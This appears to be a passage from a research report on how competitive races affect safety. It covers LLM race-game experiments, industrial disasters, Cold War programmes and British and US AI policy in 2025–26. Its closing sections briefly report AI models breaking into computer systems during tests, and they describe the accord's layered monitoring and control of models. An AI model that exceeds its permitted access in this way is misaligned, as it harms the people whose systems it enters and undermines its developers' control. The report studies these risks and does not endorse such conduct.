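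| Model and instructions | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instructions about risk | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to favour risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no instructions about risk | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without instructions, GPT-5-nano played more safely when it was ahead, as the lead-buys-time argument predicts. When the researchers told it to favour risk, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues doubt that leading made it reckless, because copies that play Unsafe more often move faster and so are more often in the lead, as in the game with people. Being ahead or behind made almost no difference to how safely GPT-5.4-nano played.

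Some models may not have tracked the race accurately enough to respond to it. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models may do better, but models differ so much that results from one are a poor guide to how another would behave, let alone a company.

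### What the leader does with the time

A leader that knows it is ahead, and whose rival won't gamble, can still choose to go faster. An invented extension of the Armstrong model gives an example. The leader has a gap of 0.8 and its rival has an enmity of 1, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8. In the extension, each 0.1 of the lead that goes to speed instead of safety raises the value of a safe AI by half of the original prize. At a safety level of 0.8, the leader's expected payoff is 0.8. At a level of 0.5, it has 0.3 left for speed, which raises the value of a safe AI from 1 to 2.5 and the expected payoff to 1.25. The leader therefore chooses 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster, although its rival isn't forcing it to.

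A lead does not remove the opportunity cost of safety. Similarly, higher prices raised injuries most at the metal mines with the best access to money. A technology company that could earn billions from an early release, or use its AI to speed up its own research, may lose a lot by delaying, even if its rivals are far behind.

Even a leader that spends its time on safety research may not end up safer. For example, it might have a choice between deploying a weak system with a 1% chance of disaster and a powerful one with a 20% chance, and choose the weak one. If research cuts the danger of the powerful system to 5%, the leader may decide it is now safe enough to deploy. That would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 5%, even though the research succeeded. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In their model, it stops once the technology is safe enough that the leader is already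 deploying the most powerful version, because further research can then only reduce the danger.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is a partial test of what happens when a rival drops out. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for its haste. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg as noting that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat had become apparent. The project's leaders still had a reason to hurry, because the United States was at war with Japan, but they were no longer racing a rival to build the bomb.

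## Company safety under threat in nuclear power, oil refining and aircraft

Studies of thousands of firms can show that injuries rise with debt, but they rarely show what managers feared or which precautions they gave up. Accident investigators can often find this out, because they can obtain a company's emails and budgets. Such evidence exists for a nuclear operator in New England, an oil refinery in Texas and Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft.

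Investigators studied those three cases because they ended badly, and cases chosen by their outcome can't show how often pressure leads to cuts. Suppose 100 companies come under pressure and 20 of them cut safety. If a company that cuts has a 10% chance of disaster and one that doesn't has a 1% chance, we should expect 2 disasters among the 20 and 0.8 among the other 80. About 71% of the disasters would then be at companies that cut safety, although only 20% of the companies did. Investigators also know that an accident followed, so an old memo about costs may look more ominous to them than it would at a company that never had one.

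A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that rich firms always pay for safety. It can also show how market pressure reaches the person who decides whether to repair a gauge.

### A utility that prepared for competition

In the mid-1980s Northeast Utilities ran the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut. Its managers expected New England's electricity market to open to competition, and their nuclear power was expensive, so they set out to make the company the region's cheapest supplier. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in a book about the company's strategy, describe a decade in which management cut spending on nuclear operations while employees and the public increasingly objected.

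Management met many of its cost targets, but the reactors suffered frequent and prolonged outages. In 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, refused to let Millstone operate until the company had corrected its problems. It also ordered the company to have outsiders oversee how it treated employees who raised safety concerns. Two of the reactors stayed shut for more than two years, and the third never ran again. The company later sold its power stations.

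The fear of such a costly shutdown should have made managers spend more on maintenance. One explanation for why they cut it instead is that they did not bear most of the loss. MacAvoy and Rosenthal examine the role of executive pay, which depended on containing costs. Suppose a cut in maintenance saves $20 million a year but raises the annual chance of a $1 billion shutdown from 1% to 5%. The shareholders save $20 million a year but lose an expected $40 million. A manager whose bonus is 1% of the savings gains $200,000 a year and may have retired before any shutdown. The board could have intervened for the shareholders, but it did not restrain the cost-cutting.

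Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes a denial that cost-cutting caused Millstone's poor performance. According to the magazine, Bruce Kenyon, the executive who took over the nuclear business, found low standards, badly maintained equipment and a damaged relationship between employees and their leaders, and concluded that the problem started with the leadership. Poor leadership and tight budgets are hard to tell apart as causes here, since either could leave equipment in bad condition.

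If the cuts did contribute, Millstone supports the view that competition lowers safety, and it suggests that this can happen years before rivals arrive. It is weaker evidence about races for a prize, because Northeast was preparing to compete on price, as English hospitals did in the 1990s.

### A profitable refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack and then into the open air, where the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180.

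*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, traced an explosion at a BP refinery partly to years of cost-cutting, which Amoco had begun before it merged with BP in 1999.

| Spending | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Fixed costs, such as wages, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |
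| Capital spending to keep the plant safe and legally compliant | 1998–1999 | 45% |
| Training budget, including neighbouring BP sites | 1998–2004 | 50% |

Several of these savings are directly relevant to the explosion. In 1999 BP combined two control-room jobs into one. A review then recommended a second operator during start-ups, but nobody filled that role on the day. The operator on duty had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising start-ups. In 2002 engineers had proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

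BP's survival was not at risk when it made these decisions. After the merger, its chief executive wanted costs 25% lower by 2001, and the Texas City managers planned to cut faster than other refiners. They measured themselves against industry rankings of cost, staffing and reliability, which did not cover the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. In October 2002 a senior executive warned that the refining business was in financial "crisis mode". But in 2004 the refinery made over $1 billion in profit, its highest ever and more than any other BP refinery. Late that year, executives asked for another 25% cut. The head of the refinery argued that this was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

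BP demanded savings in a bad year and again in a record year, which is a problem for the view that firms spend more on safety when they can afford it. The Texas City refinery may still have been short of money, however, because BP deliberately limited capital for refining, where profits were volatile. A team from elsewhere in BP found that Texas City earned 10% of the company's refining profits but used 18% of the capital that its refineries needed to meet environmental and safety rules. An audit in 2003 found that managers spent whatever money they had been given instead of asking for enough to deal with known dangers.

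A plant in a wealthy company can therefore face something like a financing constraint, but executives in head office could remove it whenever they chose. In the studies by Cohn and Wardlaw and by Charles and colleagues, cash from a company's other businesses made its workplaces safer on average. Texas City shows that such cash doesn't automatically reach a dangerous plant, so wealth isn't enough to produce safety, though it may still help.

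The refinery's maintenance spending grew by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Someone who saw only the budget might have concluded that BP was taking better care of the plant, when it was partly paying for earlier neglect.

Managers did pay attention to the kind of safety that affected their pay. Half of the refinery's bonus formula depended on costs and 10% on safety, measured by the rate of injuries such as falls. In July 2004 managers reported the lowest injury rate in the refinery's history, but leaks and other unintended releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Until 2003, BP counted the completion of repairs and other measures against fires and explosions towards bonuses. The share of this work completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to the change in bonuses.

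Danger makes a firm safer only if managers draw the right lesson from it. Accidents killed three people at the refinery in 2004, and a safety plan written eight days before the explosion included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone" within 18 months. Managers had responded to the deaths mainly by making workers follow rules more strictly, which did little to fix corroded pipes and broken gauges.

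Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that BP agreed the accident was preventable but disputed the role of the budget. In EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesman said BP's own investigation had not named funding decisions as a root cause. BP and federal investigators may differ over what counts as a cause. An operator had left a valve shut, and although more money would not have directly corrected that error, it could have paid for a second operator to notice it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on the workplace regulator to make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts.

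The cuts were probably a poor bargain for BP itself. The 45% cut in 1999 saved $33 million, and the explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. Based on these two sums alone, the cut was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such an explosion by less than 2.2 percentage points.

BP gave its other refineries the same order in 1999, so comparing them with Texas City partly corrects for selecting cases by outcome. The head of one refinery considered a 25% cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, while Texas City came close to the target. By August 2004, Texas City accounted for over 90% of that year's losses from fires, explosions and leaks across BP's refineries. The comparison shows that managers under the same pressure made different choices, but it can't isolate the effect of BP's order, because Texas City was also unusually large and complex and had been through years of cuts under Amoco.

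### An aircraft built to catch a rival

Boeing faced a more direct threat from its European rival Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that it would use up to 15% less fuel than earlier aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new aeroplane and at first played down the danger. A few months later, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, called Boeing to say the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing then decided to fit new engines to its existing 737. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

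According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

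Competition affected safety most clearly through pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator training would take time and cost airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12–15 million per MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7 to 8% of it.

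The training goal then shaped decisions about the aircraft. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines about this, although no rule required it to. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. Managers also rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training.

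Simulator training was an extreme case of residual safety, because it made the aircraft harder to sell rather than just failing to attract customers. The airlines wanted a more lenient standard, as drivers did with New York's emissions tests. Unlike the drivers, the airlines didn't know what they were giving up, since even their engineers could not judge a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

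Boeing was also under pressure to cut costs and keep to schedule. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the production schedule. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure". In 2018 a factory supervisor warned that rushed production was endangering quality and asked for a pause, but Boeing kept increasing output.

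Boeing could have paid for more tests and a second sensor. The committee cites the economist William Lazonick's finding that the company spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, and another $17.4 billion on dividends. Boeing's managers may still have felt pressed for profit, because the company had lost heavily on its earlier 787 aircraft. Boeing was rich and faced fierce competition, and the race view predicts its conduct better than the spare-money view does.

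The evidence is limited, partly because staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, though they drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The report links competition more closely to training, testing and secrecy than to MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. The chief project engineer said he didn't know about that dependence when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, which suggests confusion as well as haste. Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented a repair to the Lion Air aircraft's sensor, because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA had also handed much of its checking to Boeing, and a draft of the FAA's own review found that the certification had broken no rules.

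Fear of another accident did not make Boeing correct the problem quickly. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing worked on a software fix but asked the FAA to require even less training on MCAS than the original computer course. It recommended simulator training only in January 2020, after the MAX had been grounded for ten months. By then the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost twice the estimated price of a new design.

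### Companies that paid to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every American company that owned a reactor, because a second accident anywhere might have turned the public and the government against them all. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the industry's response, called the companies "hostages of each other". Before the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants.

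Companies may neglect safety even when an accident at one would hurt them all. Suppose an accident at any of 50 companies would cost each of them $100 million. A precaution that costs one company $20 million and lowers the chance of an accident at its plant by one percentage point reduces that company's expected losses by only $1 million, but reduces the whole group's by $50 million. No company would pay for the precaution alone, but if all 50 took it, each would spend $20 million and save $50 million. They need a way to check that no company takes the savings without paying its share.

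INPO provides that check. Its teams include engineers on loan from other companies, who can recognise poor work that an outsider might miss. The teams grade each plant, and INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. A chief executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face colleagues who know that it endangers their own plants.

The companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. It can charge less for plants with better precautions because INPO's inspectors observe those precautions on its behalf. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at someone else's plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

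The institute also depended on the NRC, because it could not close a plant itself. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had pressed the owner for years to improve, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left. Private criticism seems to have worked much better once the regulator had shown it would act.

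The companies also had an advantage that firms in a race lack, because in 1979 most were regional monopolies. An engineer could explain to another utility how to prevent a pump failure without losing customers. The companies used similar reactors too, so lessons from one plant were useful at the next. Cooperation continued after competition arrived around 2000, and Hausman and the critics of that work found no sign that the reactor sales reduced safety. But the habits and institutions of cooperation were 20 years old by then, and they would probably have been harder to build among companies already competing for the same customers.

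Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell greatly in the two decades after Three Mile Island. The decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, because the NRC became much stricter at the same time. Before the accident, NRC staff had believed that reactors' built-in safety features made a serious accident practically impossible, and had seen little need to watch operators closely. There is also selection bias, because people study INPO for its apparent success.

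Of the four cases, INPO most strongly supports the view that danger makes firms safer, but only where each company could see what the others were doing and expected consequences for neglecting safety. Even then, peer inspection did not prevent the shutdown at Northeast Utilities' Millstone plant, though the company belonged to INPO throughout its decade of cost-cutting. The shared hazard did help with the recovery. When Kenyon asked other utilities to lend managers to the closed plant, they had good reason to agree, because another accident would have hurt them too.

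## How governments have treated safety when a rival threatened

A government agency can't go bankrupt, but it depends on politicians for its budget. A threat from a rival state can therefore affect safety both by giving the agency a reason to hurry and by giving politicians a reason to fund it. Higher metal prices have a similar double effect on mines.

The histories of American space flight, nuclear weapons and submarines show how safety was affected when the Soviet threat grew and when it faded. All three programs had serious accidents. The AI policies of the United States and Britain since 2025 are a newer case, with China as the main rival.

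### The Moon race and the years after it

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The deadline gave NASA very little time, but the agency had plenty of money. By 1966 it was receiving more than 4% of all federal spending.

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The sealed cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and its hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA's review board found flammable material throughout the cabin, vulnerable wiring and no adequate plan for a rescue. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 change orders after delivery.

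Those numbers suggest haste, but complacency also played a part. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier crewed spacecraft without a fire, and it had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket carried no fuel. Three months later, the Soviet Union launched the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov in a new spacecraft whose three uncrewed tests had all failed. He died when the parachutes malfunctioned.

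NASA then flew no astronauts for 21 months, although it had less than three years left to meet Kennedy's deadline. It fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, replaced flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin's air on the launch pad. Congress created a permanent panel to advise the agency on safety. The accident increased safety investment in the middle of the race, despite the long delay this caused. NASA could accept the delay more easily because the Soviet Union had also stopped flying crews, though neither side had asked the other to.

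Rivalry still encouraged risk-taking. In 1968 NASA decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, even though the rocket's most recent test had gone badly. The main reason was that the lunar lander was late, but American intelligence had also warned that a Soviet crew might fly around the Moon first.

The United States won the race to the Moon in July 1969. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, NASA cut its quality-control staff by about 70%, according to figures that Senator Al Gore released in 1986. Its whole civil-service workforce shrank by roughly a third, so quality control's share of the staff also fell. If racing were the main cause of neglect, safety should have improved after the race was won. The Soviet threat had led the government to fund inspectors as well as rockets.

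The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather stiffened a rubber seal in one of its boosters. The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, found that staff cuts at NASA headquarters and the Marshall Space Flight Center had seriously limited safety and quality work there. The office responsible for safety across the agency had 20 people. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety. At two centres, safety staff reported to the managers whose work they had to check.

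NASA was also in a hurry again. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned 24 a year by 1990. The commission described a "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate" and traced this to the country's reliance on the shuttle for most of its launches. The agency had promised Congress cheap, frequent flights, and it competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite customers. In 1986, NASA was short of both money and time, the combination that also seems most dangerous for companies.

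After the Challenger disaster, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the boosters and created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. President Reagan also ended the shuttle's commercial satellite launches, which removed one reason to fly so often. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from the new office and how much from the slower schedule.

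The improvement did not protect the programme from later budget and schedule pressure. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The investigation board reported that the programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. It also found that managers were working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for a part of the International Space Station, in which Russia was by then a partner rather than a rival.

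### Bombs that had to be ready

With nuclear weapons, the threat from a rival affected safety more directly. After Sputnik, American generals feared that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers on the runway. From the start of the 1960s, the US Air Force kept about a dozen B-52s armed with thermonuclear bombs in the air at all times.

Some American bombers crashed while carrying nuclear weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and in 1968 a third crashed near Thule, Greenland. In the Spanish and Greenland accidents, conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In 1981 the Pentagon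 published a list of 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980.

The air force reduced the flights after Palomares and stopped carrying nuclear weapons on them after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro. The near miss at Goldsboro was not enough to change the policy while the generals thought the flights essential. The air force made the change partly because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to save the money and because missiles in silos and submarines could by then survive a surprise attack.

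The United States was slow to adopt safer designs for its nuclear weapons. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a guard with a rifle was sometimes the main protection against unauthorised use. The air force resisted locks on its own bombers' weapons, fearing that a missing code would prevent retaliation. In the 1970s engineers developed a system that isolates a bomb's firing circuits from stray electricity, and an explosive that is very unlikely to go off in a fire or crash. They wanted older weapons refitted or retired. *Command and Control*, a history of these weapons by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes how the armed services preferred to spend the money on new ones.

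In December 1990 a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee that only about half of the weapons in the American nuclear stockpile had modern electrical protection, and about a quarter had a safer, less sensitive explosive. The navy had chosen a more powerful and more sensitive explosive for its newest submarine warhead because the safer one was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it carried.

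The arms race also improved safety somewhat, since most new weapons of the 1980s included modern safety features. But safety improved fastest as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the Pentagon removed a short-range missile with an old and vulnerable warhead from bombers on ground alert. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended the bombers' round-the-clock alert. The stockpile fell from about 22,000 weapons in 1989 to 11,000 in 1994, and many of the oldest designs were retired first.

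Much of this progress required little sacrifice. A country with a smaller stockpile has fewer accidents because it has fewer weapons to have accidents with. Once the rivalry ended, the military also gave up less by grounding a bomber or retiring a warhead. New computer simulations had shown that some weapons were more likely to detonate in an accident than their designers had believed, so fear of accidents was growing as the rival threat faded.

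### Whether readiness was itself a precaution

Defenders of the flights argued that keeping bombers ready helped prevent a nuclear war, which mattered more for safety than avoiding crashes. They reasoned that a bomber in the air could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so the Soviet Union had less reason to attempt one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and an accidental nuclear explosion would kill 1 million. If the flights lower the yearly chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, they save an expected 100,000 lives a year. If they also add a 0.05% chance of an accidental explosion, they cause an expected 500 deaths, so on these numbers they look like an excellent precaution.

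One counterargument is that an accident could itself start a war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the military's records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), points out that a radar at Thule watched for Soviet missiles. If a bomb had exploded there and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken it for the start of an attack. If an accidental explosion has a 20% chance of causing a war, the expected deaths from the flights rise to 10,500, still far fewer than the 100,000 lives they save. But once missiles in submarines can retaliate anyway, the flights may lower the chance of war by only 0.005 percentage points, saving 5,000 lives while causing 10,500 expected deaths.

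The flights were a reasonable precaution when they began and later became a dangerous habit, although the aircraft hadn't changed. Readiness also never justified every omitted safety measure, since a circuit that blocks stray electricity doesn't delay a bomber's take-off. The main obstacle to that kind of improvement was money, at a time when the military had more of it than in most years of peace.

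### A navy that raised its standards during the arms race

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 men aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

Schedule pressure limited the inspection of the submarine Thresher's pipes. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested joints with a new ultrasonic method only where this would not delay the ship. They tested 145 and found that 14% were below standard. If the rest were no better, more than 400 joints were below standard when the submarine left port.

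Within two months the navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers every part of a submarine that keeps the sea out or brings the boat back to the surface. A submarine receives its certificate only if records prove that each of these parts meets the standard. A worker's assurance that a weld is good does not count. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't approve a departure from the technical standard, and a separate safety office audits both the manager and the engineers.

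The US Navy introduced its SUBSAFE safety program while it was hurrying to build 41 ballistic missile submarines to counter the Soviet threat. According to Sullivan, the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The navy had postponed some of Scorpion's safety work because it needed the boat at sea and its shipyards were busy, and had limited how deep it could dive in the meantime. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so the loss cannot be attributed to the postponed work.

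SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry always lowers safety. It may have worked partly because the navy itself bore most of the harm from submarine accidents. Losing a submarine would weaken deterrence, and losing its crew would make recruitment harder, so the precautions helped the navy compete. By contrast, an accidental nuclear explosion would have mostly harmed civilians in North Carolina or Greenland.

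However, having something to lose isn't enough to protect safety. The Soviet navy faced the same rivalry as the US Navy and lost at least three nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 1989. It had fewer resources, was trying to catch up, and had no outside body that could easily criticise it. Any of these could explain its worse record.

### The AI institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. Both have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

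In February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for dangerous abilities, but it also assesses rival countries' AI systems and opposes foreign rules that might burden American companies. In September, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

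Rivalry with China clearly shaped the American institute's new duties. It is harder to say whether rivalry weakened the institute, because a new president who disliked regulation had taken office in the meantime. The institute had also started small, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million for 2024.

Britain's AI Security Institute was much better funded. It reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. After the change of name, its planned budget fell from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years, according to figures from DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. That is a cut of 9% before inflation, while the models it tests were becoming far more capable.

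Funding then moved in the other direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. If this covers the same four years as the earlier plan, it raises the total by half, from £240 million to £360 million. The stated purpose was to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to pressure on governments to act after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

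Britain now counts much more than the institute's work as AI security. In the same package, HM Treasury lists four security items worth £415 million in total, of which the institute receives less than a third. The rest goes to detecting biological threats, developing medical countermeasures and defending computer networks. These are real safety investments, but they mostly protect against people who use AI to do harm and do less to establish whether an AI system will stay under its developer's control.

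### A month of review instead of three

In the United States, the argument in 2026 was more about time than money. In the spring, President Trump's administration drafted an order that would have asked AI companies to give the government access to advanced models before release. Trump cancelled the signing event in May because he disliked the text. He said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want anything to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

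The order he signed in June was milder, with a voluntary access period of one month instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials finished a framework for the voluntary reviews by August 1, Semafor reported, and expected it to resemble tests already under way. The government expanded its checks on AI but cut the proposed time for them by two-thirds because it feared losing ground.

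Trump treated the American lead as something to protect rather than as a chance for a longer review. In September, when asked about working with China on AI, he again cited the lead as a reason to do little: "Why would I want to do anything?" However, the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

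On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

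1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

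The accord's division of authority looks a little like SUBSAFE's, and its demand that models not break into other systems follows directly from incidents at three of the signatories. But SUBSAFE keeps a submarine without a certificate from diving to its full depth, while the accord doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model that fails an audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Gan notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

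The accord has no strong regulator behind it, unlike INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, though it acknowledges that its steps may one day become law. Rugaber and colleagues report that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They also quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that reducing the danger requires legal liability, regulation and changing "the race dynamics". According to Basu, Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

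The argument for developing AGI quickly resembles the older argument for military readiness. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race, she argues, would shorten that period. Miles Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is the danger, because fierce rivalry gives countries and companies an incentive to cut corners on safety and security.

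Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but states that fear a rival often mislead that rival, as the Soviet Union did about its own missiles. Kreps could answer that slowing down would not have made either side more honest.

### Britain asks for common rules

Britain has taken a different position from the United States. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain could act as an "honest broker" and help draw up a single set of global standards for advanced AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, and that the White House was wary of rules that might cause American firms to lose ground to Asian rivals.

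On November 30 Burnham went further and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact".

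Burnham made the call in response to two hazards. He said AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he pointed to a recent cyberattack on a British government department that AI tools had probably assisted. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget put £500 million into cyber defence, testing advanced AI and protecting public services, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending plan.

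Britain can ask for restraint more easily because American and Chinese companies lead the field and would lose the most by slowing down. Like the White House accord, the four principles do not limit speed. They could still affect a race, since agreed reporting and inspection would help each country see what the other was doing, and restraint depends heavily on that in Fudenberg and Koh's models. An agreement without the United States and China would achieve much less.

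### Which threat moved the money

| Case | Threat that changed | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1961–66 | Soviet rivalry grew | Budgets rose, but work was hurried |
| NASA, 1967–68 | Fatal fire | Rose, with a 21-month halt |
| NASA, 1970–85 | Soviet rivalry faded | Safety staff fell sharply |
| NASA, 1986–88 | Loss of Challenger | Rose, with a 32-month halt |
| Nuclear bombers, from about 1960 | Fear of a Soviet attack | Fell, as armed flights continued despite crashes |
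| Nuclear weapons, 1990–94 | Soviet rivalry faded and new dangers came to light | Rose, mostly through retirements and lower alert |
| US submarines, from 1963 | Loss of Thresher | Rose during the arms race |
| British AI institute, 2025–26 | AI incidents | Planned budget fell slightly, then rose |
| US policy on AI, 2025–26 | Rivalry with China and AI incidents | More checks, with less time for them |

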